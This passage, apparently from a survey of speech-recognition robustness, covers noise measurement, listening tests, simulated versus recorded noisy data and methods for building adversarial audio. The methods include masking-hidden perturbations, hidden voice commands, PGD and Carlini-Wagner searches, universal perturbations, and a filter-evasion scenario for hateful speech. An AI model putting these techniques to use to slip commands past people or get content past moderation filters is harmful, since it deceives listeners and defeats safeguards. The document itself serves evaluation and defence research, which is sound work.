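with the factor 20 inside the logarithm. A reader who coded this literally would get 1.3 instead of 0 dB, 2.3 instead of 20 dB and 3.3 instead of 40 dB, so every perturbation would look extremely loud. If the same reader used the formula to set a limit of 30 dB, the speech would have to be $5\times10^{28}$ times stronger than the perturbation, and nothing would be left of the attack after rounding. The error is almost certainly confined to the page. The limit printed beside the formula is correct, and the paper reports SNRs between 14 and 40 dB for one attack. Under the misprinted formula, even 14 would mean speech five trillion times stronger than the perturbation.

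### Silence and the placement of noise

The SNR of a whole file depends on how much of the file contains no speech. Suppose a recording has two seconds of speech over a steady hiss. Adding two more seconds of only the hiss doubles the hiss's total energy and leaves the speech's energy unchanged, so the SNR falls by 3 dB even though the spoken part sounds the same.

Padding also makes comparisons between noise and attacks unfair. If a tester holds the SNR of the padded file constant, evenly spread noise must be 3 dB weaker over the words, but an attacker can still concentrate all the allowed energy there.

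One remedy is segmental SNR, which averages the SNRs of many short frames. *Dompteur* (2021), a paper on a defence that tries to force perturbations into the audible range, uses it as a stand-in for perceived quality and then checks the result with listeners. The ratio has no lower limit in a frame without speech, so the software needs a rule for skipping or capping such frames, and the average depends on that rule.

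Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, measure perturbations separately in the spoken part of a recording and in the background. They define the spoken part as the continuous stretch that holds 95% of the energy. They tested perturbations built to disturb one-word commands. By the usual measure, which compares peaks across the whole file, the perturbation was below −32 dB in at least 89% of the recordings for every command, which earlier work had treated as acceptable. But when they compared average amplitudes in the background alone, it was above −32 dB in most recordings and above −20 dB in about half. The paper's demonstration page includes a clip at −32 dB by the usual measure and −7 dB by theirs.

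### Equal SNR, unequal harm

SNR does not measure how much a perturbation disturbs the recognizer. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues tested 918 LibriSpeech utterances with several disturbances at matched target SNRs. The table shows the percentage-point increase in average WER for a recognizer based on WavLM, a self-supervised model.

| Disturbance | 0 dB | 20 dB | 30 dB | 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
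| Attack on the model's internal representation | 94 | 47 | 14 | 4 |
| Attack on the transcript | 84 | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| A second person talking | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Babble of many voices | 72 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 20 dB, babble raises the error rate by one percentage point and the stronger attack raises it by 47. The study also lists an increase of only 4 points for Gaussian noise (random hiss) at 0 dB, but the noise probably never came near that level. The software scaled the other sounds to the target, but it adjusted the hiss only when it was too strong. The hiss started out weak, and its results at 0 and 10 dB are identical.

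Another reason for some caution about the noise figures is that they are the same to two decimals for WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 in all 15 combinations of noise type and SNR. Two different models would be very unlikely to match this closely by chance.

Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is more useful for comparing different levels of the same sound. In *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, listeners' ratings of speech with added noise rose gradually as the noise became weaker.

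### Masking

A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. When a 60 dB tone plays at 1,000 Hz, for example, a second tone of similar pitch must be louder than usual for people to hear it. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard parts of a recording that listeners would not miss. An attacker can use it to put a perturbation where listeners are less likely to hear it.

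Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and look for strong peaks in the spectrum of each window. A formula spreads the masking effect of each peak over the neighbouring frequencies. Adding these effects to the faintest level that people can hear in silence gives a threshold $\theta_x(k)$ for each frequency band $k$. If $p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the perturbation in that band and there are $K$ bands, the penalty is

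$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\max\{\,p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\;0\,\}$$

A perturbation that stays below the threshold in every band has a penalty of zero, whatever its total energy. The threshold is high where the speech is loud and low in the pauses.

This measure can rank perturbations differently from SNR. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) took hearing thresholds from MP3 compression and let the perturbation exceed them by a chosen margin. The average SNR was better with a 20 dB margin (21.8 dB) than with no margin (19.4 dB). But for speech, their measure of audible noise, which uses the hearing thresholds, was lower with no margin (3.05 dB) than with the 20 dB margin (5.49 dB). Listeners also rated the no-margin setting slightly higher on average, but the difference was not significant. The SNRs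 come only from successful attacks, so the averages may not cover the same clips.

### PESQ and DNSMOS

Perceptual scores estimate the rating listeners would give a recording, usually from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ), a standard from 2001, compares a degraded recording with the clean original. Engineers designed it for telephone networks and speech codecs, the programs that compress calls.

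DNSMOS rates a recording without comparing it with the original. Reddy, Gopal and Cutler built it at Microsoft to rank programs that remove background noise (*DNSMOS*, 2020). They ran 600 noisy clips through more than 200 such programs, collected listeners' ratings for about 120,000 clips, and trained a neural network to predict the ratings. In a competition between noise-removal programs, DNSMOS had a correlation of 0.93 with listeners' average ratings of the programs, compared with 0.78 for PESQ and 0.23 for the signal-to-distortion ratio, a measure related to SNR. DNSMOS had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of material. A later version gives separate scores for the speech, the background and the overall sound (Reddy, Gopal and Cutler, *DNSMOS P.835*, 2021).

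Good correlations between averages are weak evidence about a single adversarial clip. Reddy and colleagues found that when two groups of listeners rated the same clips, their ratings had a correlation of only about 0.5 for individual clips, but above 0.9 for averages over sets of clips.

PESQ is also less reliable when a system has been optimized for it. *The PESQetarian* (2024) shows that a speech-enhancement network trained to maximize PESQ can raise its score by introducing distortions that PESQ was not designed to penalize. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (2026) adds that a model trained on a score can no longer be compared on that score with models that were not. Neither paper is about attacks on recognizers, but an attacker who includes PESQ in the objective could exploit it in the same way.

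In *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples*, Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022) attacked the later version of DNSMOS itself. In their published example, a perturbation with a peak of −36 dB lowered the three scores from 4.06, 4.16 and 3.73 to about 1. They also tried to raise low scores to 5, which would help an attacker pass off a noisy clip as clean.

In a test of whether people could hear these perturbations, 35 listeners judged whether the clips in each of 30 pairs differed. Of these pairs, 21 contained a perturbation and 9 were identical. No listener got more than 17 right, but this is weaker evidence of inaudibility than it seems, because someone who always answered "identical" would score only 9. Better evidence is that no more than 10 listeners reported a difference in any pair, and one of the two pairs with 10 such reports was identical.

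### What listeners notice

Whether people appear able to hear a disturbance depends heavily on what they are asked. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed obvious control questions, and gave each participant one of three tasks. The clips came from their own attack, which uses masking, and from Carlini and Wagner's, which limits the disturbance's peak.

| Listeners' answer | Comparison value | Masking attack | Peak-limited attack |
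|---|---|---|---|
| This clip contains noise | 19% for clean clips | 23% | 66% |
| The clean clip is the more natural of the two | 50% by guessing | 66% | 82% |
| This clip is identical to the clean one | 85% for identical clips | 76% | 24% |

The masking attack passes the first test, because 23% is not significantly different from 19%. In the second test, listeners who could compare the two versions did better than chance. Carlini and Wagner had written that a small enough perturbation would be imperceptible, but two thirds of listeners heard noise in their adversarial audio even without a comparison.

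Adversarial clips designed to work in simulated rooms were much easier to notice, even with masking. Listeners reported noise in 83% of them, compared with 6% of the clean clips. In an earlier experiment, the figure for clean clips was 19%. Qin and colleagues think it fell because the obviously noisy clips made the clean ones sound cleaner, so percentages from different listening tests are hard to compare even when the question is the same.

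Schönherr and colleagues tested comprehension and quality separately, using listeners with headphones in a soundproofed room. In the first test, 22 non-native speakers of English transcribed original and altered recordings, with WERs of 12.59% and 12.61% respectively, and none of them understood the hidden text. In the second, 30 listeners, three of whom were later excluded, rated versions of each recording from 0 to 100 against the original. The original nearly always got 100. The altered versions usually scored lower, and those made without hearing thresholds scored lowest.

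In Vadillo and Santana's test, 18 listeners heard a clean clip, an altered version, and then one of the two again, and had to say which one was repeated. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Listeners were right 97.2% of the time for quiet recordings, 91.7% for medium ones and 55.6% for loud ones. Each level had only 36 trials, so the confidence interval for loud recordings runs from 38% to 72%. Some difference between levels is expected, because a perturbation of similar strength is weaker relative to a loud recording. But most of these perturbations comfortably met the −32 dB convention, so meeting it is a poor guarantee that people won't notice the change. Vadillo told the University of the Basque Country that different kinds of audio will probably need different metrics.

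The results of a listening test also depend on the listeners and their equipment. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports a survey of 25 colleagues and friends, who saw a small picture of the waveform next to each clip, which may have given them a visual clue. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that online tests cannot support claims of imperceptibility, because researchers don't control the headphones or the listener's hearing.

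### Unnoticed, or merely intelligible?

Vadillo and Santana treat imperceptibility as a requirement because an attack that people can detect is of little value, even if its success rate is high. This argument is convincing for a hidden command played near a device's owner, who could intervene. Imperceptibility also makes scoring easier, because if nobody can hear a perturbation, the words have not changed and the reference transcript is still correct.

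Other researchers require only that people still understand the original words. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021) counts an attack as successful when a human transcribes the altered recording correctly and the recognizer does not. Abdullah and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as making a person and a recognizer transcribe the same audio differently, though they also want the perturbation to be imperceptible. Intelligibility is enough for someone who wants to upload hateful speech and get it past an automatic filter, because the audience has no clean version for comparison and people are used to noisy recordings.

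A clip can meet one standard but not the other. Vadillo and Santana's listeners named the command correctly in about 94% of all clips, clean and altered, and made fewer mistakes on the altered ones. Their perturbations therefore pass the intelligibility test, but listeners easily detected them in quiet recordings. In *SirenAttack* (2019), listeners recognized 93.5% of clean commands and 92.0% of altered ones, but 38.5% of participants found the altered clips a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy. The paper calls the attack stealthy, but it meets only the weaker standard, intelligibility.

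A third standard is whether people can understand the attacker's hidden words. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) asked 25 listeners per clip to pick the hidden phrase from a list of eight. For five of the six clips, only one or two listeners chose correctly, fewer than the roughly three expected from guessing. This shows that the phrase was hidden, but the listeners could still have noticed something wrong with the audio.

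The choice of standard changes how large a disturbance is allowed. Olivier and Raj suggest 20 dB as a rough threshold for "acceptable" noise, which does not disturb comprehension, and 30 to 40 dB for "imperceptible" noise. Moving from 40 to 20 dB allows a perturbation with ten times the amplitude. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues found that the stronger attack on WavLM added 4 percentage points to the WER at 40 dB and 47 at 20 dB, so how robust the recognizer looks depends heavily on the standard. Hearing thresholds have a similar effect. When Schönherr and colleagues allowed no margin above them, the average WER measured against the attacker's chosen text rose from 1.8% to 129%, so the attack usually failed.

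*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* proposes an intermediate standard, plausibility, which allows the altered clip to sound different from the original as long as it still seems like an ordinary recording. Qin and colleagues' first question, about a single clip, is close to this standard, and they consider it the most realistic of their three. Plausibility seems the right default when the listener never hears the original. A test against uploaded speech can use the looser standard of intelligibility.

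Some newer attacks cannot use a waveform limit. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, alter an internal representation of the speech and generate a new waveform from it. Subtracting the original from the new waveform can be meaningless. For example, a 1,000 Hz tone that starts half a millisecond late sounds the same, but its peaks fall where the troughs were. The difference between the two versions has twice the tone's amplitude, which gives an SNR of −6 dB.

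To compare their attack with older ones, Liao and colleagues discarded every setting that scored below 2.5 on DNSMOS or on either of two similar predictors, NISQA and UTMOS. They then chose the most damaging remaining setting for each attack. Clean speech scored 3.07, 3.71 and 3.76 on the three predictors, and their own attack scored 2.95, 3.53 and 3.59. The 2.5 cutoff is well below all of these scores, so two attacks can both pass and still differ noticeably in quality.

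Liao and colleagues also tested the altered clips on ten volunteers, who judged 86% of the pairs of original and altered clips indistinguishable. They found no significant distortion in 92% of the altered clips heard alone, and transcribed the altered speech with a WER of 5.47%. The WER is good evidence that the speech stayed intelligible. The 86% is harder to interpret because Liao and colleagues mention no identical pairs as a control. Such a control matters because Qin's listeners called two copies of the same file identical only 85% of the time.

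## Noisy test data, recorded and simulated

To test how well a recognizer copes with café noise, a tester can record people speaking in a café or add café noise to speech recorded in a quiet room. The second method is cheaper, which is also why Ko, Peddinti and colleagues used simulated echoing speech to train recognizers in *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition*. But the system that does best on simulated noisy speech is sometimes not the one that does best on real recordings.

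### How to simulate a noisy room

Simulation starts with a clean recording $x$ and a noise recording $n$. The tester picks the noise recording, usually at random, chooses a starting point within it, and repeats it if it is shorter than the speech.

To add echo, a program convolves the speech with a room impulse response $h$, which records how a room answers a single sharp click. The response begins with the direct sound and continues with thousands of later, mostly weaker reflections. Convolution starts a copy of this pattern at every sample of the speech, scales it by that sample, and adds up the copies:

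$$(x*h)(t)=\sum_k h(k)\,x(t-k)$$

If a room adds only one echo, at half strength and two samples later, $h$ is (1, 0, 0.5), and the speech (4, 2, 0) becomes (4, 2, 2, 1, 0). A real response lasting 0.8 seconds has 12,800 values at 16,000 samples a second. Two numbers usually describe a room's response. The reverberation time, RT60, is how long the sound takes to fade by 60 dB, to a thousandth of its amplitude. The direct-to-reverberant ratio compares the direct sound with the reflections, and it falls as the speaker moves away from the microphone.

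The program then scales the noise to the target SNR, $s$, and adds it:

$$y = x*h + g\,n, \qquad g=\frac{\|x*h\|_2}{\|n\|_2}\,10^{-s/20}$$

Suppose the echoing speech has a typical amplitude of 1,000 and the noise clip 400. For an SNR of 10 dB, the noise must have an amplitude of 316, so $g$ is 0.79. For 20 dB, it must have an amplitude of 100, so $g$ is 0.25. The order of the steps matters because if the tester calculates $g$ from the dry speech and the room response then halves the speech's amplitude, the intended 10 dB becomes 4 dB. The sum of speech and noise can also exceed the largest value the file format can store. Turning down the whole mixture solves this without changing the SNR, whereas cutting off the peaks adds distortion.

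The random choices need different treatment in training and testing. To vary their training data, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, added noise to a recording with probability 0.4, at a random SNR between 0 and 40 dB, and echo with probability 0.2. If the two draws are independent, 48% of the recordings get neither. In a test, drawing afresh for each recognizer could give one of them easier recordings by luck. A tester should therefore draw once, save the speech file, noise file, starting point, gain and room response for every mixture, and give all recognizers the same audio. Publishing that list also helps when a licence forbids publishing the audio, as it did with Shah and colleagues' altered TED-LIUM recordings.

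### Collections of speech and noise

NOISEX-92, from the early 1990s, supplied noises such as factory machinery, a fighter cockpit, a car and many people talking. Aurora-2 followed in 2000, with strings of spoken digits in eight everyday noises at SNRs down to −5 dB. Its vocabulary of only eleven words makes recognition easy, and Shah and colleagues consider such early material too simple for modern systems. Aurora-4 used sentences from newspapers instead. Today's tests mostly use the following collections.

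| Collection | Contents | Use in testing |
|---|---|---|
| CHiME-3 and CHiME-4 | Newspaper sentences read to a tablet in four noisy places, with simulated twins | Everyday noise, real against simulated |
| CHiME-6 | Dinner parties in homes, with distant microphones | Conversation, distance and noise together |
| AMI | Meetings, with near and distant microphones | Effect of distance |
| LibriSpeech | Audiobook readings | Clean speech to which testers add noise |
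| TED-LIUM | TED talks | Clean speech with more varied vocabulary |
| Common Voice | Volunteers reading sentences on their own devices | Varied accents and equipment |
| MUSAN | Music, speech and noises | Sounds to add |
| ESC-50 | Five-second clips of 50 kinds of sound, such as rain and barking | Sounds to add |
| WHAM! | Background sound from cafés, restaurants and bars | Sounds to add |

MUSAN includes speech, so a tester who adds its clips has to decide whether the added words belong in the reference transcript.

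It is also hard to guess which test set will predict performance elsewhere. Likhomanenko and colleagues compared models' scores on public test sets with their WERs on social media videos, many of them noisy. TED-LIUM, with its professional recordings, was the best single predictor ($r^2=0.9$, where 1 would be perfect), and Common Voice, despite its variety, was the worst ($r^2=0.2$). They compared only seven trained models, all of one design, so the exact values may not hold for other recognizers.

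### The case for each method

In simulated data, each noisy file has a clean copy with the same voice, words and microphone, so any WER degradation must come from the effect of what the tester added on that recognizer. The tester can also raise the noise in steps to find the level at which the recognizer fails.

The accuracy a recognizer loses when café noise is added to clean speech may differ from what it would lose in a real café, because the mixture may not resemble what a microphone there would pick up. People in noisy places raise their voices and change their pitch and timing, which is called the Lombard effect, but someone reading in a silent booth has no reason to do so. A microphone also overloads when voice and noise together exceed its range, which cannot happen if the noise is added after recording. In real places, distance, echo, noise and bad equipment occur together, and their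 joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Recordings from real places include all of these effects, but they don't show which one caused the errors.

### Where recorded and simulated tests disagree

CHiME-3 allows an unusually direct comparison between recorded and simulated noisy speech. Twelve speakers of American English read sentences to a tablet with six microphones on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and beside streets. For each of these recordings in the development and test sets, the organizers made a simulated version by taking a recording of the same sentence from a soundproof booth and adding the noise they had extracted from the real recording, at the same SNR.

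Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*, report that a neural-network recognizer had similar WERs on real and simulated speech in the development set, 16.1% and 14.3%. In the test set, which had different speakers, the WERs were 33.4% on real speech and 21.5% on simulated speech. Vincent and colleagues attribute most of this 12-point gap to the test speakers, who spoke less intelligibly in noisy places than in the booth. The development speakers were about equally intelligible in both. The objection about changed speech is therefore sound, but the size of the effect depends on the speakers, and there were so few that another group could easily have produced a different gap.

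Nobody says a sentence the same way twice, so Vincent and colleagues do not expect the WERs on real and simulated speech to match. They ask whether techniques that help on simulated speech also help on real speech, and most did. The main exception was one form of beamforming, which combines signals from several microphones to favour sound from the speaker's direction. The table gives WERs on the development set.

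| Method | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| One microphone | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| MVDR beamforming | 18.2% | 10.8% |
| Delay-and-sum beamforming | 12.4% | 14.5% |
| Multichannel alignment | 10.7% | 12.5% |

An engineer with only the simulated results would have chosen MVDR, which was almost useless on real speech. MVDR relies on the voice reaching each microphone after a simple delay, without reflections, as it did in the simulation. In real places, reflections change the direction the voice seems to come from, and MVDR cancels part of the speech. Techniques for removing echo helped on real recordings but helped less, or even did harm, on simulated ones, which contained no echo to remove. A simulation is least trustworthy for a technique whose performance depends on something the simulation leaves out.

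Simulations that include a room's reflections come closer to real recordings. In *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017), several recognizers showed the same trend on real and simulated speech, with an average relative difference of about 6% between the real and simulated WERs. *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) reports that delay-and-sum beamforming cut the WER by about 12% on real speech and 13% on simulated speech.

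With recent recognizers, the gap on the CHiME sentences is often reversed, with more errors on simulated speech than on real speech. Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Mega-ASR*, tested eleven existing systems on CHiME-4, which reuses the CHiME-3 data with fewer microphones. Ten had a higher WER on the simulated speech, including Whisper large-v3, with 5.7% on real and 8.4% on simulated speech. The exception, Gemini 3 Flash, ranked seventh on real speech (6.6%) and first on simulated speech (5.7%). Simulated speech evidently does not consistently overstate or understate a recognizer's accuracy.

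Xie and colleagues also built a test set with 3,500 simulated clips and 1,500 real ones, in English and Mandarin. Kimi-Audio had a WER of 35.1% in real noise and 14.6% in simulated noise, while GPT-4o Transcribe had 13.2% and 45.8%. This reversal in ranking may come from different speech or different noise levels, because the real and simulated clips are not matched as they are in CHiME-3. A few runaway transcripts could also account for much of it.

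Simulation has a better record as training material. When Likhomanenko and colleagues trained a model further on speech with added noise and echo, its WER fell from 56.9% to 51.7% on the CHiME-6 dinner parties and rose only from 2.5% to 2.6% on clean LibriSpeech. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-ASR further on 2.4 million simulated clips, many of which combined two to five effects such as distance and echo. The resulting model, Mega-ASR, did better than the original on six of eight kinds of real recording, including noise (6.3% WER against 7.5%), and slightly worse on distant speech and electronic distortion. On real recordings with several problems at once, its WER was 2.7%, against 3.3% for the original, a reduction of about 17%. The reduction of "over 30%" in the paper's abstract holds only against weaker systems.

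Most of the systems did better on those mixed recordings than on the ones with noise alone, where the original Qwen3-ASR had 7.5%. Nobody controlled how severe each problem was in the real clips, so this does not show that combined problems are harmless.

### Effective robustness

Recognizers with nearly the same WER on clean speech can perform very differently in noise. Likhomanenko and colleagues trained one model only on LibriSpeech and another on five collections combined. On LibriSpeech's clean test recordings, the first had a WER of 2.7% and the second 2.5%. On the noisy CHiME-6 recordings, their WERs were 79.6% and 56.9%.

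Effective robustness measures this kind of difference. Taori and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for image classifiers. Applied to speech, it requires the clean and noisy WERs of many recognizers and a curve $\beta$ that predicts the second from the first. The effective robustness of a recognizer $f$ is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\beta\big(\text{WER}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)-\text{WER}_{\text{noisy}}(f)$$

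Suppose recognizers with a WER of 3% on clean speech typically have 20% in noise, and those with 2% on clean speech typically have 15%. A recognizer with 3% on clean speech and 14% in noise has an effective robustness of 6 points, because its WER in noise is 6 points lower than its clean WER predicts. One with 2% and 15% has an effective robustness of zero. A developer can use this measure to tell whether a change helped with noise in particular or improved recognition in general.

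Effective robustness depends on which recognizers define the curve. Like WER degradation, it also improves when a recognizer gets worse on clean speech. If the second recognizer's clean WER rose to 3% and its noisy WER stayed the same, its effective robustness would rise from 0 to 5 points. Training data can also skew the measure. A model trained on LibriSpeech has an advantage on LibriSpeech's test recordings that it loses elsewhere, so part of its poor effective robustness comes from an unusually low clean WER.

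This last point matters for the best-known use of the idea in speech recognition, the 2022 paper on Whisper. Radford and colleagues plotted each model's WER on clean LibriSpeech recordings against its average on Common Voice, CHiME-6 and TED-LIUM. As in the comparison with wav2vec 2.0, Whisper made far fewer errors on the other three than LibriSpeech-trained models with similar clean scores. The advantage was real, since Whisper's WERs on those three were lower in absolute terms. But they also differ from LibriSpeech in accent, subject and style of speech, so the plot does not isolate the effect of noise.

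Radford and colleagues added white noise or the sound of a crowded pub to LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with 14 models that had trained at least partly on LibriSpeech. Many of the 14 beat Whisper at an SNR of 40 dB, but Whisper beat them all in pub noise below 10 dB, so a test at a single noise level could have produced either ranking. Whisper has since lost its lead. Across three collections of noisy or distant speech, Xie and colleagues report an average WER of 10.7% for Whisper large-v3 and 7.9% for Qwen3-ASR.

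### People and machines in noise

In *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (1997), Lippmann concluded that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people on clear read speech and fell further behind in noise. Patman and Chodroff compared people with modern systems in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (2024). British listeners still beat wav2vec 2.0 and the smaller Whisper model. The large Whisper model beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, perhaps because people are better at following one voice among others.

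Human baselines often rest on limited data. The one in Radford and colleagues' robustness plot comes from a single person. For *Back to Basics* (2026), Tay, Ma and colleagues asked independent annotators to transcribe samples from WildASR, their test of difficult speech in four languages. The annotators' average error rate was 4.7%, lower than the 5.7% that seven recognizers averaged on clean read speech. This is good evidence that most of the difficult clips are intelligible, but it doesn't show how far people are ahead in echo or noise specifically, because the average combines different kinds of difficulty. The procedure also affects the baseline, since a listener who may replay a clip will usually do better than one who hears it once.

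### What the tests of 2026 found

WildASR starts from real voices and alters them in controlled ways. The table gives the average WER of the seven recognizers on English.

| Alteration | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Landline codec (G.711) | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Mobile phone codec (GSM) | 5.2% | 22.9% |
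| Short gaps filled with noise | 6.7% | 87.6% |
| Clipped peaks | 15.6% | 30.6% |

The most surprising result came when Tay and colleagues inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, in the gaps between stretches of speech. The bursts covered no words, yet they added 68 points to the WER on English conversation. In Japanese and Korean conversation, the character error rate rose to about 140%, a sign of many inserted characters. In Chinese conversation, the rise was only 10 points. On read English it was 2.5 points, so a developer who tested this disturbance only there would probably have missed the problem.

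An average can also hide high error rates on some utterances within one condition. As Tay and colleagues lengthened the reverberation time, Qwen2-Audio's overall error rate rose gradually, but the 90th percentile, the error rate that the worst tenth of utterances exceed, rose faster. They suggest treating the reverberation time at which the 90th percentile starts to rise sharply as a practical limit for using the recognizer.

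Test sets can also use simulated speakers. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 21.7% on recordings of English-speaking children and 3.7% on synthetic children's voices reading the same transcripts. The synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation of real children. Adding noise to real speech at least keeps those features.

In Xie and colleagues' results on NOIZEUS, a small collection of sentences with added noise, the gap between systems depends heavily on the chosen SNR. At 15 dB, Qwen3-ASR, Whisper large-v3 and GPT-4o Transcribe had WERs of 2.0%, 2.2% and 2.6%, close enough to treat as equal. At 0 dB, their WERs were 24.0%, 34.7% and 62.4%.

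Goswami (2026), in *Whisper-RIR-Mega*, tested five sizes of Whisper on clean and echoing versions of 1,600 LibriSpeech recordings. The paper reports a WER of 29.0% for Whisper large-v3 on the clean versions, although Xie and colleagues measured 1.8% on LibriSpeech's clean test set. The paper's figures are probably not WERs. All ten correspond to a whole number of recordings out of 1,600 (29.0% is 464), as they would if the software had counted the recordings with at least one error. If so, echo raised the number of recordings with errors by 37 for large-v3 and by 248 for the smallest model.

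Goswami concludes that larger models withstand echo better, but the paper's character error rates only partly support this. Echo raised the rate by 1.4 points for large-v3 and 0.5 points for the smaller medium model. The paper also describes its room responses as measured, whereas *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), which uses the same collection, describes them as simulated.

Lebryk and colleagues found that several recognizers still showed behavior specific to a benchmark after noise or echo was added, so adding noise to a public test set does not make it new material. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) uses a private test set instead. The team, at the voice AI company Hume, selected clips with real background sound from online videos and tested about 40 recognizers on them. The median WER was 20.5% for speech with noise, such as traffic or chatter, and 4.8% for speech with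 music. One recognizer, CrisperWhisper, had a WER of 57.2% with noise and 7.3% with music, so a single score for "background sound" would be a poor description of its performance.

Ayllon and colleagues infer that recognizers can separate music from a voice but struggle with noise that contains speech. That is plausible, but the noise and music clips contain different speech, and nobody controlled their SNRs. If people who make videos keep music quieter than traffic noise, loudness would explain part of the difference. Adding music and chatter to the same clean sentences at equal SNRs would show how much of the difference is due to loudness.

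## Attacks as a measuring tool, and what a failed attack shows

Tests with added or recorded noise estimate a recognizer's average error. Finding its worst-case error takes a deliberate search, such as an attack. The result of an attack depends on both the recognizer and the quality of the search, so a poor search makes a weak recognizer look robust.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could refute the claim by replacing the speech with something else.

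Abdullah and colleagues set out the parts of an attack on a voice system. One part is the goal, which is either targeted (one chosen transcript) or untargeted (any wrong one). Some targets are easier than others; turning "lock" into "clock", for example, is probably easier than turning it into "open".

An attacker's knowledge of a recognizer can cover its task, preprocessing, feature extraction, neural network and decoding. A white-box attacker knows all five, and a grey-box attacker knows some of them. A black-box attacker knows only the task, for example that a service transcribes English. Abdullah and colleagues add a "no-box" case, in which the attacker knows none of the five. An example is a caller who suspects that someone is transcribing the phone line.

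The number of queries is how many times the attacker can submit audio and see the result. It matters because commercial services charge for each query and may notice thousands of odd ones. The result can be just a transcript, or it can include probabilities, such as 90% for "lock" and 7% for "look". With probabilities, the attacker can see whether a change to the audio brought the attack closer to success even when the transcript stayed the same.

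Whether an attack works also depends on how the audio reaches the recognizer. A file arrives unchanged, but a telephone line adds compression, static and lost packets, and the room and the microphone distort audio played through a loudspeaker. Any of these can destroy a delicate perturbation. Of the 18 attacks that Abdullah and colleagues listed in 2020, eight worked over the air and one over the telephone.

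Abdullah and colleagues call an attack stronger the less knowledge it needs. That makes sense as a measure of danger, and they advise researchers to concentrate on black-box attacks, since the makers of commercial assistants keep their designs secret. For measuring the worst case, attacks that use more knowledge are better. An attacker with full knowledge can do everything that a less informed one can, so a white-box search should find at least as many errors. Carlini and colleagues therefore want evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do. The defender may keep a secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each recording, only if it is easy to replace and impossible to work out from the outputs.

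The limits also apply to critics. If a developer claims robustness to perturbations up to a certain size, an attack that uses a larger one may be informative, but it does not refute the claim.

### How attacks search

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient of the loss, a number that is high when the recognizer assigns the correct transcript a low probability. For each sample of the waveform, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. Attackers use the loss instead of WER because WER changes only in jumps and has no useful gradient.

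Projected gradient descent (PGD) fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the most damage:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y)$$

At each step, the program moves every sample of $\delta$ a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any sample beyond $\pm\varepsilon$ to that limit. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) ran 100 steps of $\varepsilon/40$ from a random start against the base version of Whisper. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.005, on recordings scaled to a peak of 1, the attack raised the WER from 5.3% to 76.8%. Random noise within the same limit raised it only to 5.5%, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern, not its loudness.

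The Carlini and Wagner method, from *Audio Adversarial Examples*, turns the problem round. It fixes the output $t$ and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,\ell(x+\delta,\,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

Here $\ell$ is low when the recognizer assigns the target a high probability, and $c$ sets the weight of $\ell$ relative to the size of the perturbation. Whenever the search succeeds, the program lowers the peak limit $\tau$ and continues until it finds no further solution, up to a limit of 5,000 steps. Carlini and Wagner tried ten target sentences on each of 100 recordings and succeeded in every case. We learn little about the recognizer from a 100% success rate when the attack can make the perturbation as loud as necessary, so the more informative measurement is how loud the perturbation had to be.

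Both methods build a new perturbation for each recording. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for a single perturbation $v$ that works on most of them:

$$\|v\|_\infty<\varepsilon,\qquad P_x\big[\text{CER}(f(x),\,f(x+v))>0.5\big]\ge \text{the desired success rate}$$

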